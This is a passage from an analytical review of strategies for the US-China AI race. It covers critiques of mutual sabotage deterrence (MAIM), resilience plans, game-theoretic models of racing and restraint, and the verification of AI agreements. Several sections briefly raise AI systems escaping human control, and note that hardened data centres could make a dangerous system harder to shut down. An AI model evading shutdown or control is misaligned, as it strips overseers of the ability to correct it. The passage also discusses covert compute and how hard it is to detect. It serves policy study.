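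*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), makes much the same objection. A state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it destroyed, so the threat gives it little reason to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose a less dangerous method if its rivals had threatened to attack only recursions. They also expect the later steps to deter it. That is reasonable, since the possibility of war makes D much larger than zero, but it means that the threat is strongest where carrying it out would be most dangerous.

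In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. The replies below are from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A missile launch is a clear line | AI improves in small steps | A recursion is a usable line, and vague threats can also deter |
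| Each side can see an attack coming | A rival may hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge it | Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspections would help |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise an attacker's identity | Sabotage works even if nobody learns who did it |
| Weapons for retaliation survive a first strike | They might not survive an attack by advanced AI | MAIM acts first and doesn't need retaliation |
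| Retaliation will almost certainly succeed | Cyberattacks may fail, and owners can rebuild data centres | Current projects and their supply chains are fragile |
| Weapons don't launch themselves | AI may escape human control | This gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the rules | Few officials think in these terms | MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930 |

The replies about attribution and retaliation are convincing because they follow from the difference between stopping a project and punishing an attack. The other objections are harder to answer, because a state that acts first has to know when to act and has to succeed.

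### Unclear lines and poor visibility

A state can approach superintelligence so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack, a problem Wildeford and Delaney call "salami slicing". For example, Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and outsiders would struggle to tell when the human contribution had become negligible.

The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had the same difficulty, and were divided on whether red lines for automated research would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A limit on the share of code that AI writes would be easy to state, but exceeding it would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, and one could also happen while a developer stayed within the limit.

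Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they think governments don't need an exact one. They point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney use the same policy to argue against MAIM. If the threat of nuclear war deters China from attacking the grid, it may also deter China from attacking a data centre, leaving the United States free to continue its project. The example is good evidence that vague threats can work, but it also suggests that a state threatened with sabotage can make a stronger threat in return.

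Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes two ways a government could misread its rival. It might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack needlessly, or it might do nothing because it missed a new kind of model that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better methods had let the company build it with much less equipment than American developers were using. A government that watches only chips and data centres could miss the next such advance.

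Arnold adds that each side may attack early because it expects the other to do so. A fast recursion would increase this pressure. David Abecassis, who helped draft the strict treaty by Scher and colleagues, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give rivals months or years. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to act before the recursion began, when the evidence would be weaker.

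Better spying would help, but the secrets that reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence may also help the spy's own country build it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM treats stealing a model as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Such theft could calm a rivalry for a while, but it would also give another government the model, which would not address the risk of losing control of AI.

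### Dispersed computing and the danger of escalation

MAIM is easiest to enforce while most of the important computing happens in a few huge data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers may learn to spread training across many sites, and that an owner can move work elsewhere after an attack. Supporters of MAIM reply that states wanting stability could agree to keep their computing concentrated. They might, but a state planning to cheat would have a strong reason to disperse its computing.

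If developers learned to resist both hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, calls this "a dangerously unstable situation". Better security at AI companies, which almost everyone recommends, would therefore remove the mildest options first. Hendrycks and colleagues face a related problem because they also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Companies would have to keep criminals out while leaving foreign governments a way to interfere.

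RAND's critics doubt that anyone would carry out the more violent threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. If both governments nevertheless prepared to attack, each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a mistake could start a war.

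Rendall and colleagues also warn that secret cyberattacks may already have compromised a country's defences when it enters a crisis, so both sides could expect to win. This complicates MAIM because a hidden weakness in a rival's data centre cannot deter the rival until it learns of the weakness, and then it can repair it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. A weaker country such as Russia might even prefer outright war if it gave up hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rejecting their strategy would not remove the danger. But a doctrine that treats preventive attacks as normal could make such attacks more likely. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but by June 2026 the United States had been at war with Iran, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear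 weapons.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not appear to have published a revision of MAIM in 2026, so their September 2025 reply remains their fullest answer. It is more modest than the comparison with MAD suggests, because they hope MAIM will hold for "some years", until states can move to something easier to verify.

### Surviving the race without winning it

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" instead, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence and keep its own AI close to the best in the world. Above all, it would prepare to withstand attacks and accidents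 by dispersing and hardening data centres and improving its cyber defences and disaster planning.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. A breakthrough in biology, for instance, would still need experiments and factories before it changed the balance of power. He therefore thinks governments are more likely to face a series of serious but limited dangers than a single moment when a rival takes over the world. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description, though true recursive self-improvement would not, and Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change how governments behave.

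Frelinger and Mueller developed a similar idea in their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They do not ask it to win the race or slow it down. They model the strategy on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. Missile submarines, for example, helped because a country that could still retaliate after a surprise attack had less reason to panic. Similarly, a country that expects to survive coming second in AI has less reason to cut corners or attack the leader.

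Another RAND paper, from July 2026, argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if it is more resilient to accidents and attacks. This advantage would grow if failures spread easily between companies and infrastructure. If this is right, the first country to build AGI may not get the permanent lead that both MAIM and the entente assume is possible. The argument applies to plausible intermediate outcomes, but hardly applies if the first superintelligence can take over everything at once.

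The main weakness of resilience is that it protects less against losing control of a powerful AI, the danger Tegmark fears most, than against other threats. Stronger cyber defences would help against a rogue system of limited ability, and Mazarr includes alignment work in his plan. But protecting a data centre doesn't make the AI inside it safer, and may make a dangerous system harder for outsiders to shut down.

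### How much agreement these strategies need

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty, because states can spy and make threats without one. More stable forms need verification and enforcement. Without some shared understanding, governments would have to discover each other's limits by trial and error. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might have to use an early act of sabotage to tell a rival it had crossed a line. A direct channel, such as the one Washington and Beijing are discussing for AI incidents, would be a much safer way to send that message.

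Agreements may also need deterrence. Sceptics of a treaty say that nobody can punish a great power for breaking it, and Hendrycks and Khoja propose threatening sabotage as the penalty. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly lets members disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions fail. MAIM and a strict treaty therefore both require states to detect a forbidden project in time and be willing to stop it.

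The Rideout strategy needs the least cooperation, because a country can protect its own data centres and power grid without other countries' agreement. But Hendrycks and Khoja would see a state that hardened its AI projects and refused inspections as confirming its "belligerent intentions", while Mazarr recommends hardening as a way to prevent war. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice and China believed Hendrycks and Khoja, hardening could provoke an attack. Mazarr also proposes promises not to attack first, but these are subject to the commitment problem, and he admits that they would not be enough by themselves.

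In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, another RAND paper, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for goals that the opposing camps could share. They argue that to benefit from AI, people need a way of living with it that leaves humans in meaningful control of their lives, and enough stability between competing powers to develop that way of living. Each depends on the other, because a country in constant fear of attack is unlikely to spend years making AI safe, and a stable balance between governments is worth little if their AI systems escape control. These goals give supporters of MAIM and of resilience a common purpose, but they don't settle whether governments should leave their data centres exposed.

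### Deterrence by middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China could also suffer if either of those two built superintelligence. One proposal would have France, Britain, the European Union and other willing states announce in advance which AI projects might lead them to intervene, while leaving the exact thresholds somewhat ambiguous. They would aim to push both countries into a shared system, in which an international organisation held most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and each member kept some ability to stop dangerous work.

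Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have drafted an agreement with a similar purpose. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. The European Union, Britain and Japan together produce roughly a quarter of the world's output but have only about 8% of its people, so the coalition would probably need India or several other large developing countries.

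Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would require, including threatening to sabotage the critical digital infrastructure of a former ally. He sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. European governments would also be threatening the country that supplies much of their technology and helps defend them. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, so the US couldn't attack them lightly, but it could respond by withdrawing access to American AI.

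Forethought, a research organisation, instead recommends that middle powers help the United States win the race to superintelligence and use its need for them to bargain for a share of the benefits. It recommends this because it expects American companies to build superintelligence first by default, perhaps leaving the United States with 99% of world economic output, but thinks China has a real chance of overtaking them. It is easier to imagine a European government following this advice, because doing so threatens nobody in Washington. But it would strengthen one side of the race, and middle powers may lose their bargaining power once the United States has won.

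## Whether rivals do better by racing or by holding back

Each strategy so far relies on a guess about what a rival will do. Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this claim, which it treats as central to the case for racing. A small example shows that the same race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a very different game, depending on how dangerous the players think it is.

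### A worked example

Suppose two rival countries or companies each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth −10. If both hold back, each gets 3. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100.

A lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability q. If both race, the probability is 2q, and if they avoid catastrophe each wins half the time. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to work out what each player should expect:

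| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −10(1 − q) − 100q = −10 − 90q |
| **Race** | 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q | −200q |

In the bottom right cell, the chances of winning and losing cancel out and only the catastrophe remains.

Against a rival that holds back, racing is better if 10 − 110q is more than 3, which means q must be below 7/110, or about 6.4%. Against a rival that races, racing is better if −200q is more than −10 − 90q, so q must be below 10/110, or about 9.1%. This gives three different games:

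- **Below 6.4%**, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both players race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- **Between 6.4% and 9.1%**, the best choice is to match the rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each will stay if he expects the others to.
- **Above 9.1%**, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

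| q | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 7.8 | −11.8 | −4 | Race |
| 8% | 3 | 1.2 | −17.2 | −16 | Match the rival |
| 12% | 3 | −3.2 | −20.8 | −24 | Hold back |

The kind of agreement rivals need depends on the level of danger. At 2% danger, each side has a reason to cheat, so a promise means little without enforcement. At 8%, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, so each needs only enough confidence in the other. Holding back is worthwhile if the rival is at least 40% likely to do the same. At 7%, the required confidence rises to about 77%. At 12%, a player that understands the danger will hold back without an agreement, though it would still much prefer that its rival stop too.

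It is hard to tell from public statements which game the companies think they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these answers as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But mutual restraint is better for both sides than mutual racing in every row of the table, including the prisoner's dilemma. It would be more revealing to ask each company what it would do if its rivals had already stopped and couldn't see whether it had stopped too.

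### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

The example assumes that two racers are twice as dangerous as one. Suppose instead that the probability of catastrophe is q whether one player races or both do. If the other player races, racing is then worth −100q and holding back is still worth −10 − 90q, so racing is better whenever q is below 100%.

Once the rival is racing, the size of the catastrophe no longer matters to a player's choice, because the chance of disaster is the same whether the player races or holds back. The player can only affect who wins if there is no disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the same conclusion with a more elaborate model. In that model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, so even a terrible outcome does not restrain the race, contrary to what many people expect.

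Holding back is still the better reply to a rival that holds back, as long as q is above 6.4%. So the stag hunt now extends from 6.4% to 100%, and restraint requires more trust. At 8% danger, a player would need to be about 84% sure that its rival will hold back, compared with 40% before. Even if Tegmark is right that the race is almost certainly suicidal, a player convinced that its rival will race anyway loses nothing by racing too.

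Amodei's argument that others will build powerful AI "nearly as fast" if one company refuses is close to this case. Whether it is right depends on how AI fails. If every developer uses similar alignment methods and those methods don't work, a second developer adds little danger, because the first would probably have failed anyway. But if disasters come from separate accidents, like the break-in at Hugging Face, each extra developer adds to the risk. Two developers racing each other may even be more than twice as dangerous as one, because each gives the other a reason to cut its safety work. A careful developer might still reduce the danger by beating a careless one, which is roughly Anthropic's reason for competing.

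### Rivals who disagree about the danger

So far both players have had the same estimate of q. Suppose instead that one government puts the danger at 2% and the other puts it at 8%, and each knows what the other believes. The confident government will race whatever its rival does. The worried one would hold back if its rival did, but it knows its rival will race, so it races too. By its own estimate, its expected payoff is −16, compared with 3 if both had held back.

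If the worried government's estimate rises to 12%, it holds back while its rival races alone. Its expected value is then −20.8, which gives it a strong reason to stop the rival by other means, such as a bribe or sabotage. But if the confident government's estimate also rises, from 2% to 8%, its best choice is to hold back too, because it knows that its rival will. Neither government needs a treaty for this, but each needs to know what the other believes.

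Evidence of the danger could therefore be as useful as a treaty if it persuades both governments, but it may not prevent a race if it persuades only one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom and see how much depends on them.

How bad a player thinks losing would be also matters. If losing were worth −50 in the original example, the upper threshold would rise from 9.1% to about 27%. Rendall and colleagues argue that real officials might likewise accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind an enemy. But the lower threshold would stay at 6.4%, because a player whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. In this example, then, fear of defeat makes holding back more frightening only for a player who isn't sure what its rival is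 doing, and better information could ease that fear.

### Playing more than once

Real rivals choose repeatedly, so they can punish each other. Return to the prisoner's dilemma at q = 2%, and suppose each player holds back until the other races, then races forever. A player that keeps the deal gets 3 every round. One that cheats gets 7.8 once and −4 in every later round. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Keeping the deal is better if

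3/(1 − δ) ≥ 7.8 − 4δ/(1 − δ)

which works out as δ ≥ 4.8/11.8, or about 0.41. Players who care about the next round even half as much as this one can therefore sustain restraint without a court or a police force. They may still fail to, because if each expects the other to race every round, racing is still the best reply.

This calculation assumes that the victim notices after one round. If cheating stays hidden for longer, the cheater collects 7.8 in each round until the punishment starts. The required weight rises to 0.64 if detection takes two rounds, 0.80 if it takes four and 0.93 if it takes twelve. A government that expects an election or a coup in the meantime may not give later rounds that much weight.

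A decisive lead is worse, because if a single round of racing could settle the contest, the players would be in the same position as Fearon's gunslingers, however patient they were. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield noted this danger in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They thought that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once, which would weaken developers' incentives to cooperate. They also thought the case for a definite finish line was speculative, and that companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as in many other industries. Indefinite competition would leave more hope for cooperation through repeated play, but recursive self-improvement makes it less safe to rely on than it was in 2019.

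### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help developers cooperate on safety. One is trust. The other four correspond to payoffs in the worked example, so it is possible to see what each would do:

| Condition | Change to the example | Racing always better below | Restraint always better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | None | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| More to gain from cooperating | Mutual restraint worth 5, up from 3 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
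| Less to lose if the other side cheats | Losing worth −5, up from −10 | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Less to gain from cheating | Winning worth 6, down from 10 | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| More to lose if everyone cheats | Catastrophe worth −200, down from −100 | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Making victory less valuable does the most to reduce the prisoner's dilemma. This is a problem for the entente strategy, which makes victory as valuable as possible. The strategy's promise to share the benefits would make defeat less bad, but only for a rival that believed the promise.

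Sharing technology earlier can also change the payoffs. In the model in *IAEA Solution*, a leader can share some of its discoveries in exchange for restraint from its rivals, but whether this works depends on the size of the gap between them. Under some conditions the gap must be neither too small nor too large, so the same offer might work at one stage of a race and fail at another.

Regulation, liability and customers can change the payoffs too. Askell and colleagues think this is probably why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

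### How careful to be in a race

The worked example allows only two choices, but a real developer can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this decision. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of ability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

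A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Setting μ at 2, so that ability can add up to twice as much to the score as dropping every precaution, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

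| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Extra teams can reduce the danger if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. Surprisingly, more information also makes the race more dangerous.

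When every team knows the others' abilities, the most capable team always wins, but it cuts precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The worst case is a close race between well-informed enemies. The present race looks uncomfortably similar, since developers publish their models' scores and are often only months apart.

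The result about information is less solid than the other two. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that information can lead rivals to cut corners if they learn they are nearly level, or to relax if they learn they are far apart. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose only once, so they can't use information to catch a cheat or reward restraint, which is the main reason negotiators want it.

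*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that gradually learn about a risky technology. The state that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or do nothing until it knows more. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing the race.

In this model, a state that is behind waits if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or hopelessly far behind. If it is very hostile and fairly close, it gambles on a version of the AI it doesn't fully understand. In that case, the race becomes safer if the trailing state catches up. Export controls that leave China slightly behind and badly frightened might therefore produce more recklessness than either a level race or an enormous lead.

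Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back their most powerful versions while each such deployment carries a risk above about 20%. If research reduces the risk to below about 17%, both states start deploying them at every stage, and the overall danger rises until further improvements bring it back down. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its exact percentages depend on invented inputs, but the mechanism is a familiar one: drivers go faster once they have better brakes. A partial breakthrough in alignment could have the same effect if it persuaded governments that superintelligence was just about safe enough to try.

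The number of competitors also matters in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk that AGI ends in disaster. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off on average. Mergers can therefore help in some circumstances, but they would also leave fewer people in control of the result, a drawback that anyone worried about permanent autocracy would also want to weigh.

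### When rivals can slow down together

In 2026, economists published several models of when competitors would slow down without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Each firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's.

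They find the same three zones as in the worked example. When the danger of outrunning safety research is low, the firms race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is a stable outcome and racing forever is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The boundaries between the zones are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

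With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A much smaller danger is then enough to make firms hold back, because they give up less speed by keeping pace with safety research. Stafford and colleagues seem to find the opposite because they model a different improvement, which makes a given technology safer to deploy and so tempts states to use it.

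In the middle zone, racing may be only slightly better or worse than holding back. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. The leader still races, because it has no reason to accept even a small loss if the rival won't slow down too.

Their other main result concerns secrecy. If a company's internal models become visible only when it releases them, a cheater can build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle zone, restraint then survives only if the delay before release is short enough. The maximum delay is longer when the danger is greater. If the danger rate is constant, and α, β and the other inputs are as in their examples, raising that rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the maximum delay about seven times as long. In the high-danger zone, restraint can survive any delay.

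Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, is about when rival firms stop racing for good. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both eventually stop, though rivalry can make them go further than a monopolist would. If each firm finds out slowly enough, racing forever becomes self-sustaining and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would lose ground and remain exposed to the danger until its rival noticed.

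That paper also considers a firm that suspects its rival is "crazy" and will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until the disaster comes. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Speeding up monitoring further removes this problem. An inspection system good enough to reassure people may therefore still fail if it doesn't make stopping first worthwhile.

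Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development by modeling three labs as they move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs that race take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If every lab instead follows the same limit on the share of its compute spent on making models more capable, and the limit is set at the level best for the labs jointly, the transition takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%.

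Labs in this model race for two reasons: each wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the prize before the other reason closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. Removing it after the other reason closes less, and the average share closed over the two orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

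The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, without measuring its actual strength. It also counts only the labs' own losses, leaving out the benefits customers would get from earlier AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

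The policy comparisons are more useful than the totals. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common limit would, because its rivals slow down only partway. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its compute for safety, up from 5%, reduces the risk only from 75% to about 54%. In Gan's model, labs still have a reason to race under audits and safety rules that don't limit speed.

If every lab in the model published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and unexpectedly they would all slow to the same pace as under the common limit. Gan doesn't expect actual open-source releases to work this well, because real companies publish late and keep a good deal back, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

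### What people do in a race game

All these models assume players who calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online and paired as competing companies. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did.

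The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize of 100, or the two players split it if they were level. But a winner could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

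In the 90% version, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 each over an average game of nine rounds, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. Participants still chose Unsafe often. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

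The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied each other. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later. These patterns fit the stag hunt, in which expectations about the other side matter more than the danger, and suggest that early moves in a real race could have lasting effects.

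The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players who had been safe somewhat less likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on them.

In the game, only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, and it did not harm the opponent. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to the most important feature of the dispute about AI, the risk of a catastrophe that kills the loser as well. The players were also anonymous strangers playing for small sums, who couldn't negotiate and didn't face voters, generals or shareholders.

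Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to races with up to five players. Before interpreting the choices, they checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recite the rules well but were poor at tracking who was ahead or calculating expected payoffs. Giving the models the correct arithmetic, or relabeling the two moves, could change their later choices, even though the rules were the same.

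Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play reacted differently to risk and to their opponents, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. The transcript of a simulated AI race can look convincing even when the models have lost track of the score, so anyone who uses language models to simulate Washington and Beijing would need to run similar checks first.

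## Whether cheating on an AI agreement could be detected

Rivals who care about the future can hold each other to an agreement without courts or police, but only if each notices quickly when the other cheats. For an AI agreement, each country would need to know what happens inside the other's data centres. Better technology would help with monitoring, but governments would also have to be willing to let inspectors in.

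### The trade-off between transparency and security

Countries seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races cost both sides so much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspections reveal too much. A country can show that it is keeping a deal by letting the other side look, so fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation. But inspections open enough to reveal a hidden weapon may also reveal where a country's defences are weak, and the inspecting side could exploit that in a war or an arms race.

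In their model, one country could secretly arm while another watches it. In each period a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the watcher catches it with probability τ. The first country keeps the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is what the cheat gains if the programme succeeds, k is the cost of one period's attempt and δ is the weight each side gives to the next period. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

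Suppose S is 20, G is 60, k is 1 and δ is 0.9. If the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watcher needs at least a 16% chance of catching it. If the programme is faster and has a 30% chance of success, the watcher needs at least a 78% chance of catching it.

Inspections can also be too thorough for a deal to hold. Suppose that any inspections with more than a 50% chance of catching a cheat would reveal so many secrets that the inspecting country would do better to break the deal and use them. The two sides could then agree to limit the slow programme but not the fast one. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

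Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A government that keeps inspectors out of its data centres may likewise be hiding something other than a forbidden training run.

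The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is hard to manage for data centres that train AI. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst when the restricted activity resembles civilian work and when a country keeps other secrets in the same place, and both are true of these data centres. The most valuable secret there is the model itself, a set of numbers called weights stored in ordinary files. An inspector who copied those files would have the model, so letting inspectors in carries a risk of theft that letting them count missiles does not.

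Some of the information an agreement needs is less sensitive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that disclosing who owns a data centre reveals much less than disclosing what runs in it, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is less reassuring if governments plan to sabotage each other's AI projects, because a register of data centres would then also serve as a list of targets.

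For the more sensitive information, Baker and colleagues propose computers that both sides have vetted. These computers would take in a developer's secrets and output only a short answer, such as pass or fail.

### How large a secret project would have to be

Most estimates are in H100s, the Nvidia chip that developers used widely in 2023 and 2024. In training, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.3 × 10²² a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs roughly 8,000 H100s running for a year. Each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including the servers and cooling, for a total of about 11 megawatts.

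A site of that size is close to the smallest a satellite can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit at about 10 megawatts, because a data centre above that size usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place beside such a small building. The coolers on a 1-megawatt data centre look like those on a hotel or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. In that analysis, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

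Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 and draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Training runs have also grown since the H100's release. Developers rarely publish the size of their runs, but 10²⁷ operations is plausible for a frontier model in 2026. Two of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above that level.

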